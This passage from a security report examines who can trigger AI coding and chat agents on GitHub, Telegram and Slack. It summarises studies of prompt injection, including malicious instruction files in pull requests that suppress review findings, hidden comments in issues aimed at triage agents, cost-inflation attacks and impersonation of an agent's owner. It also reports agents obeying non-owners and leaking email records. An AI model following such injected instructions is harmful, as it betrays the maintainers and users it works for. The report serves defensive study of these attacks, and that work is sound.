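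| Action | Open to | How the project enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | The model | The agent can choose only from a fixed list, and the job token applies the label, so it starts no other workflow |
| Comment on an issue | The model | The agent can post one comment per run with the job token, and the fix-drafting agent refuses commands from bots |
| Publish a release | People only | The agent has no output that starts the release workflow, and its token can't change code or dispatch workflows |
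| Deploy the project | People only | The credentials are available only in an environment where a maintainer must approve each run |

The maintainers could still let the model help with releases through GitHub's `update-release` output, which edits the description of an existing release but can't create one. Because it works on published releases as well as drafts, they should leave it out of any agent that reads strangers' issues. Otherwise, a misled agent could rewrite the notes that users rely on when they upgrade.

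## Agents started from chat

A chat agent often runs on its owner's own computer. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the intruder in the Cline case installed, connects a model to chat services such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) explain in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that commands run outside its sandbox have full access to the computer's files. A stranger who can start such an agent may therefore gain access to much more than one repository.

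The gate also has less information than one on GitHub. GitHub can report whether a commenter has write access, but Telegram has no repository role to look up, so the owner has to identify each permitted person. On many chat services, people can copy someone else's display name. A group may include both colleagues and strangers, and a message can quote or forward someone else's text.

### How OpenClaw admits a sender

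OpenClaw has separate gates for direct messages and groups. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages:

| Policy | What happens when an unknown person writes |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (the default) | The bot replies with a code and ignores the sender until the owner approves them |
| `allowlist` | The bot blocks the message and offers no code |
| `open` | The agent accepts the message, provided the allowlist contains a wildcard |
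| `disabled` | The bot ignores the message, as it ignores all direct messages |

Suppose one of the labelling project's maintainers runs OpenClaw on Telegram, and a contributor messages it for the first time. The bot sends the contributor an eight-character code that expires after an hour. The contributor passes the code to the maintainer, who approves it on the command line or in OpenClaw's control panel. OpenClaw then adds the contributor's account to its approved senders.

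A stranger gains nothing by guessing a code, because only the maintainer can approve it. The code links a chat account to a person. If a contributor reads their code out over the phone, the maintainer knows which waiting request is theirs. A maintainer who approves requests without checking the code this way could approve an impostor, since impostors receive codes too.

According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, each of the bot's accounts can have at most three waiting requests, and any more are ignored until there is room. Three strangers could therefore keep the contributor out for up to an hour unless the maintainer dismisses their requests. Dismissing a request doesn't block the sender, who can ask again.

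The first approval can also grant more access than the maintainer intends. If the agent has no command owner yet, approving someone on the command line also makes them the owner, who can change the configuration and approve commands. In the control panel, making someone the owner is a separate choice. Maintainers who use the command line should therefore approve their own account first.

By default, all direct messages share one conversation. This suits one person using their own agent from several devices, but once the maintainer approves the contributor, both people's messages enter the same history. The contributor might be able to ask about something the maintainer told the agent, and the contributor's text could influence how the agent handles the maintainer's next request. The `dmScope` setting can give each sender a separate conversation. OpenClaw recommends separate conversations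 when people share an agent, and separate installations when they don't trust each other.

### Groups and mentions

Approval for direct messages doesn't admit anyone to the agent in a group. Suppose the maintainers add the agent to the project's public Telegram group. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, a message there has to pass these gates in order:

1. **Group policy.** The default is `allowlist`. The value `disabled` drops every group message, and `open` skips the allowlists.
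2. **Allowlists.** The group and the sender both have to be permitted. If the group allowlist is empty, the agent accepts no group messages.
3. **Mention.** By default, the message has to mention the agent. Otherwise the agent doesn't start, but OpenClaw may keep the message as context for a later request.

On Discord and Slack, the group allowlist names servers or channels. Owners who allow a channel should check whether they have also limited the senders in it.

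The mention requirement keeps the agent from answering every message in a busy group. A mention shows that a message is probably meant for the agent, but it doesn't verify the sender's identity, because anyone who can post can type the agent's name. OpenClaw also counts some actions as mentions when the sender doesn't name the agent, such as replying to it on Telegram or quoting it on WhatsApp. Owners can't turn off either of these.

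When the group policy is `open`, a mention is the only remaining requirement for starting the agent. OpenClaw considers this normal for a private room whose members the owner trusts. For rooms that strangers can join, it advises keeping "sender allowlists or mention gating". Mention gating alone is too weak for an agent with useful tools, because any stranger in the room could start it by typing its name. Even in a private room, adding a member gives that person access to the agent without any change to its settings.

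GitLab's *CVE-2026-32006* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. When the software checked whether a sender was permitted in a group, it also accepted accounts approved only for direct messages. The owner's settings were correct, but the software combined the group and direct-message lists, which should have stayed separate.

### Names that other people can copy

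Like GitHub, Telegram gives each account a permanent number, while a username can pass to someone else. OpenClaw's Telegram gate originally accepted either, so an entry for `@alice` could admit a stranger who took over the name.

OpenClaw had a simpler version of the problem with Nextcloud Talk, another chat service. It compared its allowlist with both the sender's permanent ID and their display name, so anyone could pass the check by changing their display name to match a listed ID. The developers' tests had confirmed that matching by name worked but had not checked whether it was safe.

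Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the layer that receives chat messages. In an earlier group of 35 advisories about that layer, 13 involved allowlists that relied on changeable identity fields. The developers fixed the Telegram and Nextcloud flaws by removing the name comparison. They also wrote a repair tool that replaces Telegram usernames in existing allowlists with account numbers, so the fix would not lock out people whom owners had properly approved.

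The researchers attribute the repeated mistake to each connection having its own identity check. They recommend one shared check that accepts only permanent identifiers. Later advisories support this. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the same kind of flaw in OpenClaw's Slack allowlist, which the developers fixed in version 2026.5.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849*, published on June 16, 2026, describes another in the Discord allowlist, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* lists versions before 2026.5.7 as vulnerable. One of the 13 earlier advisories also concerned Discord.

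Telegram allowlists in OpenClaw now accept only numbers, but owners can still use display names in `toolsBySender`, a separate setting that controls which tools each person's requests may use in a group. If an owner gives someone extra tools there by display name, anyone who copies that name could get the same tools, so it is safer to use the account ID.

Leaving the identity check to the model is less reliable still. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents on Discord and invited twenty AI researchers to test them for two weeks. In one test, a researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impostor in the channel where it already recognized the owner, but not in a new private channel. A check on the permanent account ID would have given the same result in both channels.

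### A permitted message with someone else's words

Suppose a stranger posts a bug report in the Telegram group without mentioning the agent. No run starts. A maintainer then replies to the report, mentions the agent and asks it to investigate. The maintainer's message passes both the sender and mention checks, so the model receives the request together with the stranger's report, including any prompt injection in it.

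OpenClaw controls this separately, through `contextVisibility`. The default, `all`, keeps quoted messages, thread history and forwarded material as received, whoever wrote them. `allowlist` keeps only text from permitted senders. `allowlist_quote` keeps that text and the one message the sender explicitly quoted or replied to.

For the bug report, `allowlist` would remove the text that the maintainer wants the agent to read. `allowlist_quote` seems the best compromise, since it admits the report but leaves out the rest of the strangers' conversation. A configuration for the group might look like this, with invented account and group numbers:

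```json5
{
  channels: {
    telegram: {
      dmPolicy: "pairing",
      groupPolicy: "allowlist",
      groupAllowFrom: ["482913507"],
      groups: { "-1004829135070": { requireMention: true } },
      contextVisibility: "allowlist_quote"
    }
  }
}
```

Only the last setting departs from OpenClaw's defaults for what the model reads. GitHub's integrity filtering has the opposite default on public repositories.

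The OpenClaw filter covers only material that the chat service supplies alongside the message. Like GitHub's filter, it can't pick out a stranger's words that a maintainer pastes into their own message. It also doesn't cover web pages or files that the agent opens later.

Tool limits don't fully solve the problem either. OpenClaw selects tools based on who made the current request, not whose text is in the prompt. If the maintainer may run shell commands, the agent can run them while reading the stranger's report. Owners can avoid this by denying the shell to everyone in the group, including themselves, and running group conversations in a sandbox. They can still use all their tools in direct messages.

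OpenClaw doesn't treat a stranger's quoted text as a security bypass by itself, because it separates starting the agent from supplying context. But an owner could easily assume that a sender allowlist controls both.

### The four gates in Claude Code's channels

Claude Code can also receive chat messages, through a feature called channels. A channel is a small server that sends outside events into a Claude Code session that is already running. Anthropic includes Telegram, Discord and iMessage in a research preview. For a message to reach the model, each of these has to allow it:

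- **The organisation switch.** Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans block channels until an organisation owner turns them on. Organisations that use API keys through Anthropic's Console have channels on by default, unless they deploy centrally managed settings, in which case an administrator has to enable them. Individual Pro, Max and Ultra users without an organisation skip this check.
- **The list of approved plugins.** A channel comes as a plugin, an add-on for Claude Code. By default, only plugins on a list that Anthropic maintains can act as channels. Team and Enterprise administrators can substitute their own list.
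- **The session option.** No channel is active until the user starts Claude Code with `--channels` and names the plugin. Installing or configuring the plugin isn't enough, and the user has to opt in again for each new session.
- **The sender allowlist.** The plugin silently drops messages from anyone whose ID the user hasn't added. Telegram and Discord users add the first ID by pairing, as in OpenClaw. On iMessage, messages that users send to themselves pass automatically, and they add other people by hand.

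If the organisation switch is off, the server still connects and its tools still work, but chat messages don't arrive. The model may therefore still be able to send something through Telegram, even though nobody can start work from there.

Developers can bypass the plugin list with the `--dangerously-load-development-channels` option. The user must confirm it in an interactive session, and it has no effect in an unattended one. The bypass covers only the plugins the user names with the option, and the organisation switch still applies. An administrator who wants to block every channel therefore has to leave that switch off, because developers can bypass even an empty plugin list.

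Permission to send messages can include permission to approve the agent's actions. Some channels forward Claude Code's approval requests to the chat so that the user can respond while away from the computer. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through such a channel can approve or deny tool use. A maintainer who gives a contributor access to ask questions may also be letting them approve shell commands on the maintainer's computer. Anthropic's setup guide tells users to restrict access to their own account after pairing.

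The sender check has the same limit as OpenClaw's. For example, an error tracker's alerts in a channel may contain text that a stranger typed into the project's software, and permitting the tracker does not verify who wrote that text.

### Whose permissions a workplace agent uses

An agent in a Slack workspace usually serves many people, so its operator has to choose whether it acts with the sender's permissions or those of a shared account. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, uses both. Anthropic says that when someone mentions it in a channel, it acts through service accounts that an administrator set up. In a one-to-one message from a person with a connected Claude account, it uses that person's account and connections.

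By default, anyone in a channel where Claude Tag is present can ask it to work, and they all get the same access. Suppose the maintainers' employer connects its main repository to an engineering channel. A salesperson in the channel who can't open the repository directly could ask Claude to read it or propose a change. This resembles Hardy's compiler, except that the company deliberately let everyone in the channel use the shared authority.

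With this arrangement, an administrator sets up access once, a request works the same way for each colleague, and the logs show what the agent did under its own account. But it also makes channel membership a form of permission, and the people who add colleagues to a channel may not think of it that way. Anthropic lets organisations restrict Claude Tag to people in their Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to certain roles.

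That restriction covers messages that people post directly. Claude Tag may still respond when an app or automated workflow mentions it. For example, if a company's workflow posts each customer complaint form to Slack and mentions Claude, a customer could start the agent by submitting a form, even without an account in the company's Slack.

Claude Tag may also answer a message that doesn't mention it. Administrators can turn this off for a channel, but even then the agent follows replies in threads it has joined.

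A Slack message doesn't show the sender's role in a repository, so people who use GitHub's Copilot from Slack link their GitHub accounts. According to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack*, only someone with write access to every repository in a session can start or steer that session.

| | Claude Tag | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start work in a Slack channel | Anyone there, by default | People with write access to every selected repository, excluding guests |
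| Identity in a channel | Shared service accounts | GitHub's Copilot app |
| Identity in a direct message | The sender's account, if connected | The sender's linked GitHub account |

Copilot's check would stop the salesperson from starting a change, but the salesperson's messages could still influence one, because Copilot reads the whole thread, including posts from people who can't start Copilot themselves. GitHub suggests using a direct message to limit what Copilot reads. If a project already requires approval before merging, GitHub by default requires one more approval for pull requests that Copilot opens from a shared conversation.

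The wording for Microsoft Teams is looser. GitHub (2026) announced in August that anyone in a Teams conversation could help "plan or steer the work", but only people with write access could trigger changes. A company that needs to know exactly who can direct the agent should test this before connecting an important repository.

Anthropic's earlier Slack integration ran under the sender's account. Anthropic warns that Claude may follow directions in other people's messages and advises using the integration only in trusted conversations. The sender's account limits what the agent can reach, but if the sender has access to private code, an attacker can try to use that access through prompt injection.

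### Channels shared with another company

Slack Connect lets two companies share a channel. Claude Tag doesn't answer there by default, but an administrator can choose the "Channel only" setting to let people from the other company give it work.

Suppose the maintainers' employer shares a channel with a customer and chooses this setting. Anthropic removes the access the channel would normally inherit from the workspace. But if an administrator attached a private repository directly to the channel, the agent can use it for the customer's staff too. The customer's staff can also ask the agent to read and change its notes about the channel. "Full access" gives the agent no more than this in a shared channel.

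An administrator should check a channel's repositories, connections and notes before sharing the channel with another company. On the Enterprise plan, the role restriction can keep the other company's people from using the agent. The corresponding restriction on the Team plan doesn't always work in shared channels, so a Team customer who wants to exclude those people has to leave Claude Tag off in those channels.

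Even when the other company's staff can't start the agent, the agent may read their messages as context for a colleague's request. Copilot has the same problem when those staff post in a thread it uses as context. GitHub bars Slack guests from starting Copilot but doesn't give a separate rule for Slack Connect. People at the other company would normally fail the write-access check, though someone who works on both companies' code might pass.

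### Evidence on agents left open

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many chat agents accept messages from anyone. The best evidence shows what can happen when people other than the owner can reach an agent.

In the Discord experiment, Shapira and colleagues let both owners and other participants talk to agents that had unrestricted shell access. In one case study, the agents carried out most requests from non-owners, and one agent disclosed 124 email records. These results show that an agent's own judgment is a poor substitute for a sender allowlist. The experiment was exploratory and involved a few agents and people who were trying to break them, so it doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

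Network scans give a much larger number. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March 2026, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. But these figures describe the server that runs the agent, not its chat settings. An exposed server might still refuse unknown senders on Telegram. An agent on a home computer could accept messages from everyone on Telegram and not appear in the scan, because it can collect messages without opening a port to the internet.

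The settings are complex, which gives some reason to expect mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels, with complicated precedence between them, and that an audit may miss an error when the written policy is valid but isn't what the owner meant. An owner may have opened a group to everyone deliberately or by mistake. To measure how common the mistake is, researchers would need to see the settings and ask the owners what they intended.

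## What has been measured

Researchers have focused on GitHub because anyone can read a public project's workflow files, whereas chat agents' settings are private. They have counted the rules that limit who can trigger an agent, attacked copies of real workflows, and searched public issues for attempts by strangers.

### How many workflows have a gate

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, an analyser that traces event text into prompts. Of the 1,033 reusable AI actions they started with, only 21 had a built-in check on who was starting the run. Among the ten actions that workflows used most, only Anthropic's main action and OpenAI's had such a check.

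They then ran TaintAWI on 13,392 public workflows that used such actions. In 881 of them, text from outsiders could reach a prompt unless a gate stopped it.

| Effective gate | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Only the one built into the action | 306 |
| Only one that the workflow's author wrote | 27 |
| Both | 29 |
| None | 519 |

There were 362 workflows (41%) with an effective gate. The action supplied a gate in 335 of these workflows and authors wrote their own in 56, so authors rarely add one. Workflows with only the built-in gate might not have been open without it, because an author who knows about that gate has less reason to write another.

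Wang and colleagues reviewed the remaining 519 workflows by hand and judged 496 of them exploitable. In 391 cases a stranger could influence a change on GitHub, which might be only a label or a comment, and in 307 they could influence a command or another tool. In 429 cases the stranger's text could enter through issue titles or bodies, which a labelling agent has to read.

The count may include paths that look open in a file but fail in practice, for example because a secret is missing. It also omits some open paths that TaintAWI misses. Wang and colleagues checked 400 reports made by other scanners but not by TaintAWI, and 13 were real. TaintAWI would probably also miss indirect entry, where the agent fetches outsiders' text itself, because the tool looks for that text in the workflow.

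The confirmed cases are very unevenly spread across the actions:

| Action | Built-in check on the caller | Confirmed cases | Workflows using it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | Yes | 13 | 5,212 | 0.25% |
| OpenAI's codex-action | Yes | 14 | 492 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | No | 20 | 227 | 8.8% |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | No | 31 | 244 | 12.7% |
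| GitHub's ai-inference | No | 393 | 795 | 49.4% |

These rates are calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts, and their paper doesn't report them. They are consistent with the idea that a closed default protects projects, but they don't prove it, because people use these actions for different jobs. GitHub's ai-inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and many projects use it to summarise new issues, most of which come from strangers. Anthropic's main action often runs only when someone mentions Claude, and the workflow file then contains no prompt for TaintAWI to find. The two Anthropic actions make a closer comparison. The one without a check has a rate about 35 times higher, but people may also choose it for different work.

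Copying also explains part of the ai-inference figure. GitHub's template for summarising issues pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so an answer that a stranger had influenced could run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the answer as a variable, but 93 of the 519 workflows still used the old version.

In Google's example workflow for scheduled triage, a later job checked that the model had chosen valid labels but not that the issue number belonged to an issue in the batch. A stranger could therefore write an issue that made the job relabel a different one. Google has fixed the example, which more than 100 workflows had adopted in some form. A project that limits an agent to a few labels should also restrict which issues the agent can label.

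Wang and colleagues prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown flaws in repositories that seemed to be in use, but 102 of those repositories had no private way to receive a report. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

A newer study, *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), examined 9,265 agentic workflows from active repositories in October. Of those that start from issues or comments, 85% restrict who can trigger them. The difference from the earlier 41% doesn't show that restrictions doubled in a few months, because the two counts cover different workflows. The 41% covers only workflows where outsiders' text could reach a prompt, while the 85% covers every workflow with those triggers but leaves out general-purpose AI actions. *GHAgentCI* records the restrictions that workflow files declare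 and doesn't test whether they work.

In the same data, only 55% of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target` restrict the actor, which leaves about 147 that don't. GitHub's default block on that event should stop those in public repositories, unless an administrator permits them.

Checking the actor is also of little use for many runs. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from GitHub's agentic workflows over 90 days, and 45% of the non-empty logs came from scheduled runs. For scheduled runs, the important question is whose text the agent reads, and neither count of gates covers that.

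Some workflow authors put a defence in the prompt instead, but Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, found one in only 9.4% of the agentic workflows they labelled. Wang and colleagues wouldn't count such a defence as a gate.

### Attacks on real workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026; first published in June and later revised) tests what happens when someone attacks, which counting gates doesn't show. The researchers built a tool that creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack and inspects the result. They tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and repeated each test five times.

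Tests on the real software found attacks that simulators missed. Of 69 combinations of attack and setup, 14 succeeded on GitHub. The best of three simulators missed ten of those 14 and the other two missed all of them, mostly because the simulators don't reproduce the files and credentials on a real runner.

In real runs, one attack through a `workflow_run` job worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the job never started because its condition, which may not have been meant to block outsiders, tested a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks.

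Isbarov and colleagues then added defences and tested them against nine attacks delivered by pull request. They also measured how much each defence hindered five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Job token not left on the runner after checkout | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
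| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The author filter, which lets the agent run only for authors on a trusted list, had the best result because all nine attacks in the test came from authors outside the list. The filter refused them before the model read anything, and it would have refused any other attack from an unlisted author, however sophisticated. The test did not include cases where a maintainer calls the agent on a stranger's text or an attacker uses a trusted account. Isbarov and colleagues also note that the filter does not protect against a harmful file that someone has already merged.

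The share of tasks lost also depends on the test. A filter like this would block nearly everything the labelling agent is meant to read, even though a loss of one task in five seems small.

Not leaving the token on the runner is the easiest defence to recommend. It takes one line in the checkout step and had no downside in these tests. It stopped three of the attacks, all of which relied on finding that token.

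### Instruction files from a stranger

The most important finding is that an outsider can give instructions to the agent that is about to review their pull request, before anyone has merged it. Projects keep standing instructions for coding agents in files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`. The agent loads these files before it starts work and treats them as guidance from the project's owner. When a workflow checks out a pull request, it gets the contributor's version of these files.

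In one test, a pull request added both code with a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded that kind of flaw from the reviewer's job. Claude reported the flaw only when the file was absent.

The same text often failed in the pull request's description. Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models:

| Model | Attacks in a description or issue that worked | Attacks in an instruction file that worked |
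|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Four models resisted every attack in a description or issue but followed both instruction files. This is mostly because the software around the model presents an instruction file as the owner's without checking its origin, so the model can't identify who wrote it. A model can learn to distrust a description because its input shows that a contributor wrote it.

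Withholding secrets from forks doesn't block this path, because an agent can write a misleading review without them. Maintainer approval doesn't block it either if the maintainer approves the run without noticing the file.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout blocked the attacks that used them, but reviews can then no longer cover documentation. Removing only Markdown may not be enough for long, because agents keep adding support for other kinds of configuration file. Gemini CLI, for example, also loads custom commands from a different format, which Isbarov and colleagues didn't test. Loading all agent configuration from the default branch would be a more general fix, much as GitHub already does with the workflow file under `pull_request_target`. An agent that doesn't need the code can skip the checkout.

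Two of the instruction-file attacks also worked five times out of five on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Isbarov and colleagues wrote the workflows used in those tests, so the results provide little evidence about either company's own agents.

### What five runs can show

On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. Five failures don't rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

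Isbarov and colleagues give a 95% interval for each result. For an attack with no successes in *n* runs, the upper limit is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* ≈ 1.96

If none of five runs succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is 43.4%. By the same method, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 56.6%. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success, and a public project may give an attacker that many tries.

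This matters much less for the author filter, which compares an author with a list and should give the same answer every time. The models' results are uncertain, so the zeros in the table of models are weaker evidence than they look.

Isbarov and colleagues also reworded two of the attacks ten times each, and the results didn't change. This makes it less likely that the results depended on the exact wording, but the researchers ran each version only once, on one model.

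All nine models now have successors. Newer models may do better, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did against instruction files. But Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both, so the next release won't necessarily solve the problem.

### Attacks that run up the bill

A stranger can also cost a project money without stealing anything. Isbarov and colleagues sent pull requests with the longest description GitHub allows, written to keep the agent working. The attack succeeded against all four providers' agents.

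With Anthropic's action and Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost the project $1.11 when the agent complied. A refusal still cost $0.32 because the model had to process the text first. The action also resends the conversation at every step, so the project pays for the same long text several times. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that 100 pull requests would cost $32 to $111, though they didn't run a campaign of that size.

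These are small sums for a company, but they could hurt a volunteer project, and opening a pull request is free. The author filter helped because it stopped the run before the model read anything, while removing the agent's tools didn't help. A project that wants to stay open to strangers could reject very long text before calling the model and limit how often each person may start a run. At five runs an hour, the example limit in GitHub's documentation, one account could cost the project at most about $5.55 an hour at these prices.

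The bill can grow much faster if the attacker controls more than the description. *SkillBloat* (2026) describes harmful skills that make a coding agent do far more work than a task needs. On one very simple task, the cost with OpenAI's Codex rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Capping the agent's output reduced the waste but sometimes kept it from finishing the task. A check on who starts the agent wouldn't help if a maintainer had installed the skill.

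### What strangers actually write

The experiments show which attacks can work but don't measure which ones people attempt. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real attempts by searching 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden in HTML comments, like the instructions in the attack on Copilot.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two models narrowed these down, and software removed text that came from a project's own templates. Nakibly and Babo then reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI agent. The second model had labelled 1,019 of those items as attacks, but the manual review found that only 32 were.

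| Purpose of the hidden text | In issues | In pull requests | In comments and reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 511 | 287 | 721 | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 89 | 260 | 25 | 374 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 14 | 309 | 22 | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 39 | 4 | 0 | 43 |

Attacks made up 2% of the findings, or about one in 3.3 million items. Most of the rest was harmless and came from people with a role in the project. Owners, members and other regular participants wrote 94% of the text that coordinates a project's own agents. A typical example is a hidden note in which one agent claims a task so that others don't work on it.

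The attacks came mainly from outsiders. Repository owners' accounts posted 13 of the 43 attacks, but 11 of those were bait that one person put in their own repositories to catch other people's agents. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no tie to the project and one came from an account that no longer exists. The median age of the accounts Nakibly and Babo could check was 2.8 years, and only two were less than a month old, so a rule that blocks new accounts would have stopped very few of the attacks.

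The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 17 targeted an issue-triage agent and 19 targeted repositories of six large technology companies. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the workflow file. The low overall rate is therefore not very reassuring for a well-known project with a triage agent.

Issues carried 39 of the attacks, so the `issues` event, which starts the labelling agent, is the most worrying trigger. The count of zero attacks in comments is less reliable, because Nakibly and Babo collected every new public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 but relied for comments on an archive that had become very incomplete. They also didn't count instructions that weren't hidden, so the true number of attacks is higher.

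On November 10, 34 of the 43 posted attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five newer models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and the larger of two GPT-5.6 models followed none of them. The smaller GPT-5.6 model followed eight, seven of which were aimed at triage agents. This is a concern because a small, cheap model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue. Although Opus followed none of the attacks, it returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which would also leave the issue without a label.

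No model followed an attack once the hidden comments were removed. But deleting all hidden text would break the projects that use it to coordinate their agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend deleting only what outsiders wrote.

Nakibly and Babo give similar advice to projects whose agents act on hidden notes. In 10 projects, they found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, so the software that reads such a note should first check who wrote it. They didn't examine whether these projects do that, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real notes.

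Microsoft reported in June 2026 that it had also seen such attempts in public repositories, including instructions hidden in an issue. In another case, a fork of a large documentation project let anyone start an agent by opening an issue, and the agent could read files and propose changes. Someone posted a supposed feature request, and the agent opened a pull request with code that could have stolen website visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged it. Microsoft suspects that the person was using the fork to test attacks. It gives no counts, so its report doesn't show how often people make such attempts.

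These attempts led Microsoft to test Anthropic's action, configured to let people without write access trigger it. The action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could access the model key. Anthropic fixed this in May by blocking access to the sensitive system files. Projects that had kept the default gate were much less exposed.

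### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to know how many real attacks succeed. Nakibly and Babo counted attempts and replayed them offline, which doesn't show what the targeted agents did at the time. A project may not notice or report a theft. Cline is a rare case with a public account, but the first step of the attack is still uncertain.

There is also no study comparing an opt-in setting, a reviewed allowlist and a structural refusal on the same job. Wang and colleagues' data come closest for opt-in settings, but the projects in that data used the actions for different jobs.

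For reviewed allowlists, the most important unknown is how often a reviewer catches a bad change. The nearest evidence is about ordinary code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, and compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 changes that reviewers had approved even though they introduced one. These counts don't show what share of defects reviewers catch, because the researchers found the two groups in different ways and some defects may never have come to light. Reviewing a one-line allowlist change is also a different task, because the change is easier to read than most code but the reviewer has to know what the agent can do. Researchers could measure the catch rate for allowlists by giving reviewers realistic changes, including some that let anyone trigger the agent, and counting how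 many of the bad ones they approve.

It is just as unclear how much these rules hinder honest outsiders. About two-thirds of the log archives that Khelifi and colleagues downloaded were empty, and when they examined 2,900 of the empty ones, 2,699 showed only skipped jobs. A job may be skipped because a gate refused an outsider or because a comment didn't contain the agent's command, and the logs don't always show which. In one triage run that did leave a log, GitHub's integrity filter had hidden the issue, and the agent reported that it couldn't do its work. To measure how often these rules block people with genuine bug reports, researchers would need the reason for each refusal and a way to judge whether the person meant harm.
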